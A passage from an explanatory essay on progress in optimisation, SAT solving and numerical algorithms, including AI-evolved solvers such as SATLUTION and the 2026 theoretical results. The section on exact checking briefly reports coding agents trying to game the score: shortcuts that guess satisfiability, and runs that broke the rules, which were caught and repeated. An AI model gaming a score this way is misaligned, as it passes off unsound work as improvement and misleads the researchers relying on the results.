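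That is about as large as the ninefold gain that the best linear programming solvers made between 2001 and 2020. But the baseline is a young solver of the same type, so the figure doesn't measure how the new solver compares with simplex or barrier methods. Huang and colleagues report clear advantages for the GPU approach on extremely large problems and promising results on some others.

Accuracy is the main limit. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) says that researchers traditionally thought first-order methods too inaccurate for general use, but it reports strong performance for PDLP. Huang and colleagues put the usual tolerance of GPU solvers at around one part in ten thousand. For the bakery, that would be an error of about 2.4 grams of flour, which hardly matters, but a user who needs an exact corner may still have to finish with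 simplex.

Mixed-integer programs benefit less from GPUs because each node of the search can need different calculations, while a GPU works best when all its cores do the same thing. Faster linear programming also wouldn't make many more models solvable. In Bixby's 2015 test of 3,550 mixed-integer models, the solver found no solution for 107, and slow linear programming was the obstacle in 54 of those.

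Progress in linear programming had slowed but had not reached its limit, much as in the 1980s. In both periods, a different kind of method sped it up again. The recent gains are harder to credit to algorithms alone, because PDLP's approach helps most on chips that the older methods can't use well.

### New theory in 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released papers that settled two of the field's largest open theoretical questions, as Kalai (2026) recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

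The Hirsch question is how many edges apart two corners can be. In the bakery's four-sided region, you can get from any corner to any other along at most two edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the number of edges needed is always at most some polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. OpenAI disproved this, so a simplex method that only moves along edges between exact corners can't run in polynomial time on every problem.

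This changes very little for users. The linear programming researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that real simplex codes don't follow this idealised path. For example, they slightly shift the limits or costs, and she and her colleagues had already shown that simplex methods which shift the limits run in polynomial time. The smallest counterexample also has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI model's estimate that she quotes.

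OpenAI's other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. This means that the number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial limit that depends only on the number of variables and constraints, whereas earlier polynomial methods could also need more operations when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The result is a major advance in worst-case theory, but it comes with no measured gain in running time, and the field's history gives reason for caution about expecting one. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first polynomial algorithm for linear programming, yet Huang and colleagues know of no widely used solver that includes it.

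### Solver improvements made by AI

AI systems have begun to improve the practical software too. A mixed-integer solver must make many choices that theory doesn't settle, such as which variable to branch on or which cuts to keep. *MILP-Evo* (2026) has a language model write code for both choices. SCIP runs each candidate program on real problems, and the system keeps those that perform well and has the model alter or combine them. *Evo-B&B* (2026) takes a similar approach to branching and to the order in which the solver explores nodes, and reports strong results on four benchmarks. It lists a more efficient search and better generalisation as future work, so it isn't yet clear how much of the gain would carry over to a general-purpose solver.

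*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) gives clearer numbers, though for heuristics, which look for good solutions without proving they are optimal. In a scheduling problem where jobs pass through a series of machines, the starting algorithm's solutions averaged 3.0% worse than the reference solutions. Four coding agents reduced this gap to between 1.0% and 1.7%.

On the travelling salesman problem, the agents reduced the average gap from 0.371% to between 0.003% and 0.008%, an improvement of at least 44-fold over the original program. In a control, reducing the original program's population size from 300 to 100 alone lowered the gap to 0.022%. Compared with that version, the agents' improvement was between 2.6-fold and 6.2-fold.

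Gains were smaller where people had already competed hard. Starting from a solver derived from the winner of a 2018 industrial contest, three agents reduced wasted material from 5.96% to between 5.86% and 5.92%. All these results come from the same problems the agents used to develop their code, so they may overstate the improvement on new problems.

An agent can also write a new program for each problem. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave OpenAI's model ten MIPLIB problems that had stayed open through nine years of solver development. He asked it to design a specialised algorithm for each and to prove the best bounds it could. A single agent worked on each problem, for about 30 minutes on average across all his tests. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that the model proved three of the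 MIPLIB answers optimal in 11 to 34 minutes. Conventional software had found one of these solutions in 2019 after 11 hours, but nobody had proved it optimal.

Rybin chose the problems himself and let the model search the internet, and for a few of the problems he tested, the optimal solution was already in the literature. His results can't be turned into a yearly rate, because the old solvers have no finishing time and the agent's own computation has to be counted too.

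Still, they point to a kind of progress that solver benchmarks don't measure. Koch and colleagues noted that several old problems could be solved only by reformulating them or writing a special-purpose program. This work used to take an expert's time, so it made sense only for valuable problems. If an agent can do it in half an hour, it makes sense for many more problems, even if the general-purpose solver doesn't improve.

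## SAT solvers

A SAT solver determines whether any plan meets all the conditions, which is simpler than finding the best plan, as a mixed-integer solver does. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software. The field has held regular competitions since 2002, so it has a good record of old solvers and test problems. AI systems now rewrite some of the best solvers, which makes SAT solving a useful test of automated research in a mature field.

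### How clause learning works

SAT is short for satisfiability. Each variable is true or false, and each condition is a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Suppose you are inviting Ann, Bob and Carol to dinner, with three clauses:

1. Ann stays away, or Bob comes.
2. Ann stays away, or Carol comes.
3. Bob stays away, or Carol stays away.

You could try all eight guest lists, but each extra guest doubles the number. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning instead:

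1. Make a guess, such as that Ann comes.
2. Work out what follows. Clause 1 now requires Bob to come, and clause 2 requires Carol to come.
3. Look for a conflict. Bob and Carol are both coming, which breaks clause 3.
4. Trace the cause. Clause 3 requires Bob or Carol to stay away. Carol was coming only because of Ann, so Bob or Ann must stay away. Bob was also coming only because of Ann, so Ann must stay away.
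5. Add "Ann stays away" as a new clause, take back the guess and continue. If the solver next guesses that Bob comes, clause 3 keeps Carol away, and every clause holds.

The new clause saves work later. Without it, a solver that had already made guesses about ten other guests might run into the same conflict under each of their 1,024 combinations.

When no solution exists, the learned clauses also form a proof of that. Each one follows from earlier clauses, and the last is a contradiction. A separate program can check each step, so users don't have to trust the solver.

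The method leaves many choices open, such as which variable to guess next, when to restart the search and which learned clauses to delete. Solvers make these choices with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work well.

### Why worst-case theory predicts so little

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, so a method that solved every formula in polynomial time would also give fast solutions to a wide range of other hard problems, but nobody knows of such a method. A formula with a million variables has 2^1,000,000 possible assignments, yet modern solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables.

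Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that random formulas are very hard to solve, while formulas from real problems tend to take much less time. A likely reason is that real formulas contain groups of variables that depend mostly on each other. A conflict then involves only a few guesses and yields a short, useful clause.

Theory predicts more about problems with a particular structure, such as sets of XOR constraints. An XOR constraint can require an odd number of its variables to be true. Clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for sets of these constraints, while Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations, solves them in polynomial time.

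Clause learning still takes exponential time in the worst case, so it would not count as progress in Sherry and Thompson's survey. Researchers have to measure progress in SAT solvers by running them.

### Three decades of solvers on the same machines

For *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected competition winners and other notable solvers from 1992 onwards, repaired the old code, and ran all the solvers on one cluster. The table shows how many problems five of these solvers solved from three competitions.

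| Solver | 2002 (100 problems) | 2011 (300 problems) | 2022 (400 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatELite, 2005 | 64 | 156 | 148 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 75 | 212 | 191 |
| Maple, 2016 | 74 | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 80 | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 80 | 245 | 284 |

As in mixed-integer programming, measured progress depends on the test set. Between 2011 and 2021, the number of problems the best solvers could solve rose by only 5 on the 2002 set but by 93 on the 2022 set.

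The competition's choice of problems probably exaggerates progress on the newer sets. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* requires each team to submit 20 new problems. At least half must take MiniSat, a solver from the 2000s, more than a minute and be solvable by the team's own solver. This rule removes problems on which old and new solvers would do equally well.

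Some of the oldest programs also failed for reasons other than speed. Siege, from 2003, stopped without an answer on 102 of the 2022 problems.

From 2011 to 2022, each year's winner typically solved about eight more of the 2022 problems than the previous winner, but the gains were uneven. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 all solved 237, while Kissat, the 2020 winner, solved 31 more than the 2019 winner.

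*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware gain of about 16% a year over a similar period, so SAT algorithms may have improved slightly faster than the 5 to 15% a year that Grace found in contests.

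### A few ideas or many small ones

Clause learning changed the field, but it needed good engineering. GRASP, the 1997 solver that pioneered it, solved only 7 of the 2022 problems, fewer than the 14 solved by a 1992 program without it. Chaff, from 2001, solved 47. It tracks only two alternatives in each clause and skips the clause until one of them becomes false, which makes working out the consequences of a guess much faster.

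Later gains came from many smaller ideas. Solvers began simplifying formulas before the search in 2005 and during it in 2009. From 2016 they switched between a mode suited to finding solutions and one suited to proving that none exist. Most of these ideas modestly increased the number of problems solved. For example, MiniSat solved 135 of the 2022 problems alone and 148 with SatELite's simplification added.

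Biere and colleagues made their comparison partly to answer Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, two SAT researchers who had argued that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades. Both sides have a point, because the number of solved problems more than doubled between MiniSat in 2005 and Kissat-MAB in 2021, but the best solvers still used clause learning.

### SATLUTION

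A field that advances through many small, clearly scored code changes should suit automated research. The best test so far is SATLUTION, a system from researchers at Nvidia and the University of Maryland (Yu, Liang and colleagues, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, 2025).

They gave it five solvers from the 2024 competition: kissat-sc2024, kissat-mab-dc, kissat-mab-binary, BreakID-Kissat and AMSAT. This was a strong start. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that its new version of Kissat won all three gold medals in the main track that year. SATLUTION then repeated this cycle 70 times:

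1. A planning agent studies the code and earlier results, and proposes a change.
2. A coding agent edits the solver and records what it changed and why.
3. The system compiles the solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas, to catch crashes and obvious mistakes.
4. It runs the solver on harder formulas with known answers. It checks each solution by putting the values into the formula, and each proof with a separate program. If anything fails, the coding agent has to repair it.
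5. A solver that passes runs on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition. With 800 computers, this takes a little over an hour.
6. The results go back to the planning agent, and the system adds rules against any new kinds of mistake.

Both agents were Anthropic's Claude models. The main score was the penalised running time that the competition uses for its rankings. This is the average time per problem, with each unsolved problem counted as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. The team withheld this score from the agents for the first 33 cycles so that they would improve the solver in general instead of gaming the score.

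The team then ran its best solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which it had not used in development. The table also gives the official figures from *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025).

| Solver | Solved in SATLUTION team's test | Solved in competition | Official penalised time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION's best | 347 | did not enter | – |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, winner | 334 | 327 | 2,265 seconds |
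| Kissat-public, second | 331 | 321 | 2,423 seconds |

SATLUTION also had the lowest penalised time in the team's test. Solving 13 more problems than the winner would reduce the average penalised time by 160 to 325 seconds if the times on other problems stayed the same. The official winner beat the runner-up by 159 seconds.

On the 2024 problems, SATLUTION had a lower penalised time than both the 2024 and 2025 winners. This is weaker evidence, because SATLUTION had trained on these problems.

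The team spent $1,938 on the language models and used about 90,000 processor hours, which would cost $9,000 to $13,500 to rent. Testing solvers therefore made up more than four-fifths of the total. That total excludes the time of the researchers, who wrote the initial rules, the correctness checks and the testing system by hand. When the agents ran without human help, they often struggled with wrong answers and memory errors, so people stepped in. In the later stages, the researchers also chose the broad strategy and left the details to the agents.

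### How the gain compares with a normal year

In a typical year from 2011 to 2022, solvers improved by about eight solved problems out of 400. At that rate, SATLUTION's 13-problem lead over the 2025 winner equals about a year and a half of progress.

This may understate the gain, because the 2025 winner left only 66 problems unsolved. SATLUTION cut that number by 20%. From 2011 to 2022, winners cut the number of unsolved problems by about 5% a year on average, so by this measure SATLUTION's lead equals about four years of progress. Kissat made the largest cut of any single year in that period, also 20%, in 2020.

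Both estimates are rough because they compare different sets of problems. They also leave out some of SATLUTION's work. It started from 2024 solvers, so it had to match a year of the field's progress before it could take the lead. Yu and colleagues say the whole process took only weeks.

### Is the result as strong as it looks?

SATLUTION mostly recombined known techniques. For example, it used symmetry breaking from BreakID, which avoids searching interchangeable parts of a formula more than once. It also added bandit methods to control several parts of the solver, shifting effort towards whichever option has worked best so far. The changes came to more than 10,000 lines and were so entangled that the team could not work out how much each one helped.

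Human experts also build on existing solvers. The runners-up to Kissat in 2024 were modified from older versions of Kissat. Relying on recombination may limit how long the gains continue, though. SATLUTION improved fastest in its first five to ten cycles, when it could combine the strengths of its starting solvers, and more slowly after that.

Testing on the 2025 problems only partly guards against tuning to particular formulas. Codel and colleagues report that 184 of the 400 problems were new submissions and the rest were older. New problems may also resemble old ones, because teams often work on the same applications for years. Yu and colleagues report their top three solvers, and if they picked these by their 2025 scores, luck would explain part of the lead. But even the third of these solved ten more problems than the winner.

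SATLUTION did not enter the competition, and its team ran the comparison on their own machines. The change of machines alone raised the two leading solvers' totals by 7 and 10 problems, so a lead of 13 is not large. But all the solvers ran under the same conditions, which makes the ranking more reliable than the exact totals. Competitors must publish their code, but Green and colleagues describe SATLUTION as closed-source, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

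Yu and colleagues also call the 2025 winners human-designed, which is wrong for the solver in first place. Ding, Luo and colleagues built that solver using DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose them and Claude 3.7 to write the code (*A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, 2025). They mainly changed one function in Kissat. SATLUTION therefore beat another AI-assisted solver by 13 problems, and Kissat-public, from Biere's group, by 16.

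### Smaller solvers and younger methods

Earlier systems changed much less code. *AutoSAT* had a language model write new heuristics for EasySAT, a simple clause-learning solver, and kept the ones that worked best. The resulting solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but beat Kissat on only 4.

Program size was one obstacle. *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) notes that leading solvers contain more than 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while a typical model could take in only about 200,000. SATLUTION's agents could work across hundreds of files, so they could start from the best solvers available.

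Work on a less developed method has produced much larger gains. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) used language models to redesign a memcomputing solver, which simulates a physical system that settles into a solution. They tested it on planted 3-SAT, random formulas with three alternatives in each clause and a hidden solution.

With 1,810 variables, the new solver needed about 125,000 steps on a typical formula, compared with 3.1 million for a tuned version of the original. With 2,560 variables, it needed 655,000 steps, a gain of at least 38-fold, since the original had not solved half of the formulas after 25 million steps.

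These figures count simulation steps instead of running time, and the baseline is another memcomputing solver, so they don't show that the new solver can compete with Kissat. The study does suggest that an automated search can find large improvements where people have done less work.

The search was also sensitive to how the system scored its designs. One run with a fixed scoring formula written by an expert produced a solver that could handle most test problems with 2,560 variables, but a second run with the same formula reached only 640. Two other fixed formulas produced no improvement.

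### AI-written solvers in the 2026 competition

For 2026, the SAT Competition's organisers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. Under the rules in *Competition Tracks*, these solvers can't win the regular prizes but are eligible for awards of their own. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account of that summer's conferences by the research group SAtRes, reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track, solving 276 problems. The winning solver combines Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool.

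Green and colleagues report that their solver won the "SAT track," apparently the ranking for formulas that have a solution. The solver is built from more than a hundred AI-written programs, each specialising in one kind of formula.

In a later experiment, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to two hours to write a solver for each of 189 families of formulas from past competitions. They kept a fifth of each family for testing. On average, each solver took an hour and a half to produce and cost $37.

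One specialised solver detected that its input formulas described rooks on a chessboard. It could prove that no solution existed by showing that the conditions required more rooks than the rows could hold. A general solver works only with the clauses, so it would have to search.

For each family, Green and colleagues compared the specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the training formulas. The specialist won in 64% of families, and its penalised time, which included the time to check answers, was about 5 times better on average. The researchers found no new algorithms in the AI-written code. The agents had picked suitable methods from the literature and implemented them efficiently.

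Specialist solvers save time only if people use them often enough. In simulations, writing one was the best choice for most families of formulas once a user had more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. In tests with five real applications, specialist solvers beat the existing tools on new problems in only two. Some of the other three applications used faster methods that the specialist solvers did not support.

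### The value of exact checking

Because a separate program could check every answer, these projects could use code that nobody had read. Without such checks, an automated search can easily reward the wrong thing. In an early trial without its full set of rules, SATLUTION's agents tried shortcuts that guessed whether a formula had a solution. Seven of the 20 cycles failed, and eight made the solver much slower. Green and colleagues also audited all their agents' work and repeated seven runs that had broken the rules.

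Checking early also saves time. Before Yu and colleagues added quick tests, some errors appeared only after a full run, which wasted at least an hour and a half each time. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) likewise finds that language models are most useful for improving solvers when the system automatically compiles, checks and times each attempt.

Checking a proposed solution is fast, but checking a proof that none exists can be slow. Codel and colleagues say checking such a proof takes roughly as long as solving the problem, and the competition allows checkers nine times as long as solvers. An agent can also reduce solving time in ways that make checking slower. In one of Green and colleagues' problem families, the specialist's score was 917 times better than the baseline before checking and 3.6 times worse after it. Across all families, checking cut the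 average advantage from 12-fold to 5-fold.

Exact checks also can't show whether a correct solver will be fast on new problems. SATLUTION used most of its 90,000 processor hours to measure speed. Research on training language models also needs measurements that take a lot of computing, but it usually has no exact way to check the result.

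## Numerical methods: linear algebra, simulation and the Fourier transform

In 2026, AI systems found much better theoretical step counts for numerical methods, the algorithms behind weather forecasts and engineering simulations, but the programs people use have hardly changed. This is the opposite of what happened with SAT solvers, which kept getting faster while worst-case theory was of little use to engineers. Some numerical methods had matured in practice decades earlier, and solvers for Poisson's equation show how that happens.

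### Four methods for Poisson's equation

Poisson's equation describes, among other things, the steady temperature inside a block of metal that contains heaters. To solve it, engineers divide the block into a grid. The temperature at each point is the average of its six neighbours' temperatures, plus an amount for any heat released there. A cubic grid with n = 64 points a side has n³, or 262,144, unknown temperatures and the same number of equations.

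Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools, uses one equation to remove one unknown from the other equations, and repeats this until one unknown is left. If we number the points layer by layer, each equation involves only unknowns up to n² places away. Removing one unknown then changes about n² coefficients in each of about n² equations, so removing all n³ unknowns takes about n⁷ steps.

Successive over-relaxation starts with a guess and sweeps through the grid, adjusting each temperature using the average of its neighbours. Setting each temperature to exactly that average takes on the order of n² sweeps, because a change at one side of the block spreads slowly to the other. In 1950 David Young showed that overshooting the average by the right amount reduces this to about n sweeps.

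The conjugate gradient method of 1952 solves the equations by searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. On its own, it also needs about n sweeps. In the 1970s researchers reduced this to about √n by adding a preconditioner, a rough version of the equations that is easy to solve.

Multigrid uses several grids at once:

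1. Sweep the full grid a few times. This removes errors that jump from point to point, but barely changes errors that vary smoothly.
2. Move the remaining error to a grid with half as many points a side, where a smooth error looks more jagged, and sweep again.
3. Continue to coarser grids until only a few points remain.
4. Pass the corrections back to the finer grids, with a few more sweeps on each.

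The table's step counts omit constant factors. The two middle methods have an extra factor of log n because a finer grid justifies a more accurate answer.

| Method | Growth in steps | Steps for n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| Successive over-relaxation | n⁴ log n | 101 million |
| Conjugate gradients, preconditioned | n^3.5 log n | 12.6 million |
| Full multigrid | n³ | 262,144 |

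Multigrid's work is proportional to the number of unknowns. Each coarser grid has an eighth as many points as the one before it, so all the coarser grids together add a seventh to the work on the finest one. The number of sweeps also stays the same as the grid grows. Full multigrid removes the log n factor by solving the coarsest grid first and using each solution as the starting guess for the next finer grid.

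Any method has to write out n³ temperatures, so the only improvements left are in constant factors. Achi Brandt, who helped make multigrid practical, set a target of solving the equations with less than ten times the work of checking them once. Checking takes about 8 operations per point, so a solver that meets the target needs at most about 80. A method that needed only one operation per point, which is impossible, would be at most about 80 times faster.

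The same constant, 80 operations per point, reduces multigrid's historical speedup over elimination from the 16.8 million times implied by the table to about 200,000 times.

The sequence also leaves out a competing method that Roger Hockney published in 1965. It uses the Fourier transform to solve the equation on a regular box in about n³ log n steps, or 1.6 million here, which is fewer than preconditioned conjugate gradients needed a decade later. Multigrid's main advantage over Hockney's method is that it also handles irregular shapes and uneven materials.

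John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine analysed elimination for computers in 1947, and Brandt published his guide to multigrid in 1984. Between those dates the step count in the table halved 24 times, an average improvement of 57% a year. The rate at which the step count grows with problem size can't improve any further. Researchers have since worked on methods for harder equations and for parallel machines, where the coarsest grids have too few points to use thousands of processor cores.

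### The science advisers' claim

Computer scientists have often used cases like this to argue that algorithms matter more than hardware. The best-known statement of this view is a sidebar in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). It claimed that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, as quoted in StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011). Ed Lazowska, who co-chaired the PCAST working group, said that algorithms made even the exponential gains of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, "look trivial", according to UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011).

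*Algorithms Rule Performance*, by the programmer brianpeiris, quotes the report's example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to the speedup, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

The phrase "many areas" is fair, but the example is far from typical. Its figures match those for Bixby's production-planning model, an extreme case even among linear programs. Most of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware at a problem size of a million.

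Problem size matters for Poisson's equation too. Replacing elimination with multigrid reduces the work by a factor of n⁴, ignoring constant factors. That is a factor of 16.8 million with 64 grid points a side, but only 10,000 with 10.

### Matrix multiplication in theory and practice

Poisson solvers improved in theory and practice together. Matrix multiplication, which does most of the arithmetic in a neural network, improved mainly in theory.

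Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Complex numbers illustrate how to use fewer. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which takes four multiplications to compute directly. Three are enough if ad + bc is computed as (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, which reuses ac and bd but requires a few more additions.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar trick that multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so one can divide each large matrix into four blocks, apply the trick, and then apply it again to each of the seven smaller products. The number of multiplications for n-by-n matrices then grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, ten rounds of this reduce the multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

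Numerical libraries seldom apply every possible round of Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. One round removes an eighth of the multiplications but requires 18 additions of whole blocks. These additions fetch two numbers from memory for each operation, whereas the ordinary method can reuse a number many times once it is in fast memory. Strassen's method also has weaker accuracy guarantees, and chip designers build circuits for the ordinary method.

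Theorists kept lowering the exponent anyway. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) lists the recent records. The last column below shows the result of applying each exponent to matrices with 1,000 rows, ignoring the constants.

| Record | Exponent | Steps for 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 264 million |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 13.4 million |
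| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 13.0 million |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 5.9 million |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.6 million |

The best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell by about 0.004 in the 36 years to August 2026 and by 0.12 in the following two months. OpenAI's proof of 2.25 showed that an algorithm with that exponent exists but did not construct one. Pass then constructed one, which makes it easier to see why the algorithm is useless in practice.

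His method computes c + 2 polynomial products with c multiplications. To multiply many polynomials by the same polynomial A, it subtracts from each one a shifted copy of the next, multiplies the differences by A, then shifts the results and adds them up. Everything cancels except the first and last products. These lie far enough apart to read separately, and the gap between them has room for part of another product.

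Each packing gains only a factor of 1 + 2/c, and the encoded polynomials become slightly longer. By combining packings, Pass can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000. The algorithm gets close to 2.25 only when c is large, which means that each packing saves almost nothing and the algorithm has to combine a great many packings. Pass describes the resulting constants as "enormous".

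Smaller schemes look more practical. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, found a scheme that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Methods known since 1970 need only 46, but they require xy to equal yx, which isn't true when the entries are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's scheme works on such entries, so one can apply it repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, which gives an exponent of 2.79. Used once, it needs only 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method and has the same memory overhead.

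OpenAI's November proof that an exponent of 2.25 is optimal settled much less about matrices of ordinary size. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the proof also shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, for every n. For 1,000 rows that minimum is 2.8 million, about 1/94 of the count for Strassen's method in the table. Nobody knows how close a usable algorithm could come to it.

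### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each frequency in a signal, such as a second of sound. Doing this directly for N samples takes about N² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about N steps. Splitting each half again in the same way, until single samples remain, gives log₂ N levels and about N log₂ N steps in all. For a million samples, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

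Later improvements were small, so by operation count the FFT was mature almost from the start. The basic version takes about 5N log₂ N arithmetic operations, and a 1968 version takes about 4N log₂ N. In 2023, Josh Alman and Kevin Rao lowered the constant to 15/4 for lengths that are powers of two (Yao and Liu, 2026, *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*). The drop from 5 to 15/4 is an efficiency gain of a third over 58 years, or 0.5% a year.

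Most people also thought that N log N was the best possible growth rate. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by an internal model, that takes on the order of N(log N)^(1 − ε) steps. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, gives ε as 10⁻¹³ and says the result has no practical value "for now". For a million samples, the improved formula saves about three parts in ten trillion.

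Online contributors then competed to increase ε. Yao and Liu, using OpenAI's Codex, raised it to 0.0030201659, about 30 billion times the October figure. Even if the constants were equal, that would still save less than 1% on a million samples.

Yao and Liu's proof combines 11,640 copies of a basic building block. Each job in the resulting construction acts on at least 21 to the power 11,640 coordinate axes, a number with more than 15,000 digits. To improve on the previous certified figure by 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, they had to raise the number of copies from 7,760 to 11,640.

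On 24 November OpenAI made most of this race obsolete with a new proof. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof concerns linear circuits, in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available. Such a circuit needs at least on the order of N√(log N) gates to compute a Fourier transform of length N, and about that many are enough, up to a factor of an arbitrarily small power of log N.

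The faster method starts with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only additions and subtractions. It writes this transform as a product of many simple operators and processes many inputs together. A polynomial then gives almost all the results exactly, and its degree grows only with the square root of the number of operators. The positions where the polynomial fails are known in advance, and the method corrects them separately.

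The ratio between the old and new formulas is √(log₂ N), which is 3.2 for a thousand samples, 4.5 for a million and 5.5 for a billion. A tenfold gain would need 2¹⁰⁰ samples. OpenAI gave no explicit constants or implementation for the method, so nobody can say at what size it would overtake the FFT, or whether it would do so at any realistic size.

The circuit model also ignores memory access, which Maier says dominates the running time of real FFT programs, and it allows weights of any size. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that a linear circuit needs on the order of N log N gates if none of its weights is larger than one, the size of all the FFT's weights. Any circuit that beats the FFT's growth rate must therefore use larger weights, which can magnify rounding errors.

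### Multiplying large integers

The October release also included a faster method for integer multiplication, a problem closely tied to the Fourier transform. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, you can multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other and add up the products that belong in the same column. The column totals are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying gives 7,006,652. For long numbers, a computer gets the column totals faster by taking the Fourier transform of both lists of digits, multiplying the results point by point and transforming back.

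Harvey (2026) recounts the earlier records in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. A 1971 method by Arnold Schönhage and Strassen multiplies n-bit numbers in on the order of n log n log log n steps. Martin Fürer improved on it in 2007, and in 2021 Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n, which most experts believed was optimal. OpenAI's method lowers the exponent of log n by 2⁻¹⁸².

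Harvey regards this as a huge advance and the tiny exponent as irrelevant, because any fixed power of log n eventually outgrows log log n, and the gains of 2007 and 2021 were smaller than log log n. With an exponent of 2⁻¹⁸², however, the new saving overtakes log log n only when the length n itself has more than 2 to the power 2¹⁸⁹ binary digits.

Even the earlier records gave little speedup at practical sizes. For numbers a billion bits long, log log n is about 5, so all the improvements since 1971 amount to at most a factor of 5, ignoring constant factors. GMP, a standard library for large-number arithmetic, still uses the 1971 method for its largest inputs.

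vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, traces the new method's saving to one step. The algorithm rebuilds the Fourier transform from Walsh transforms that run along many axes at once. It can compute these slightly faster than before, but only when there are very many axes and a very large batch of transforms to process together.

A field can be mature in practice while its theory can still advance, so a burst of theoretical results is weak evidence that useful gains will follow. The results took little effort by human standards. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result in the October release used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. For the Fourier transform, this kind of research changed a growth rate that had stood for six decades, but it has not reduced running times in practice.

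The ideas may prove more useful than the algorithms. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but he has no doubt that some of the ideas would be put to practical use if the relevant mathematicians understood them.

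## Neural network architectures and optimisers

Neural networks have some of the largest measured gains of any kind of algorithm, though nobody can prove much about how efficiently they learn. Numerical methods, by contrast, gained a great deal of theory in 2026 but almost no speed. Two frequently cited estimates for neural networks are a 44-fold gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019 and a 22,000-fold gain in language models in the decade or so to 2023. Later experiments suggest that much of the language-model gain depended on ever larger training runs.

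### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known networks until they matched AlexNet's accuracy, with the correct label among their top five guesses for 79.1% of test photographs. They calculated the total computation by multiplying the FLOP needed per photograph by the number of training photographs and the number of passes through them. A network can therefore save computation by learning in fewer passes or by using fewer FLOP per photograph.

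| Network | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from less work per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
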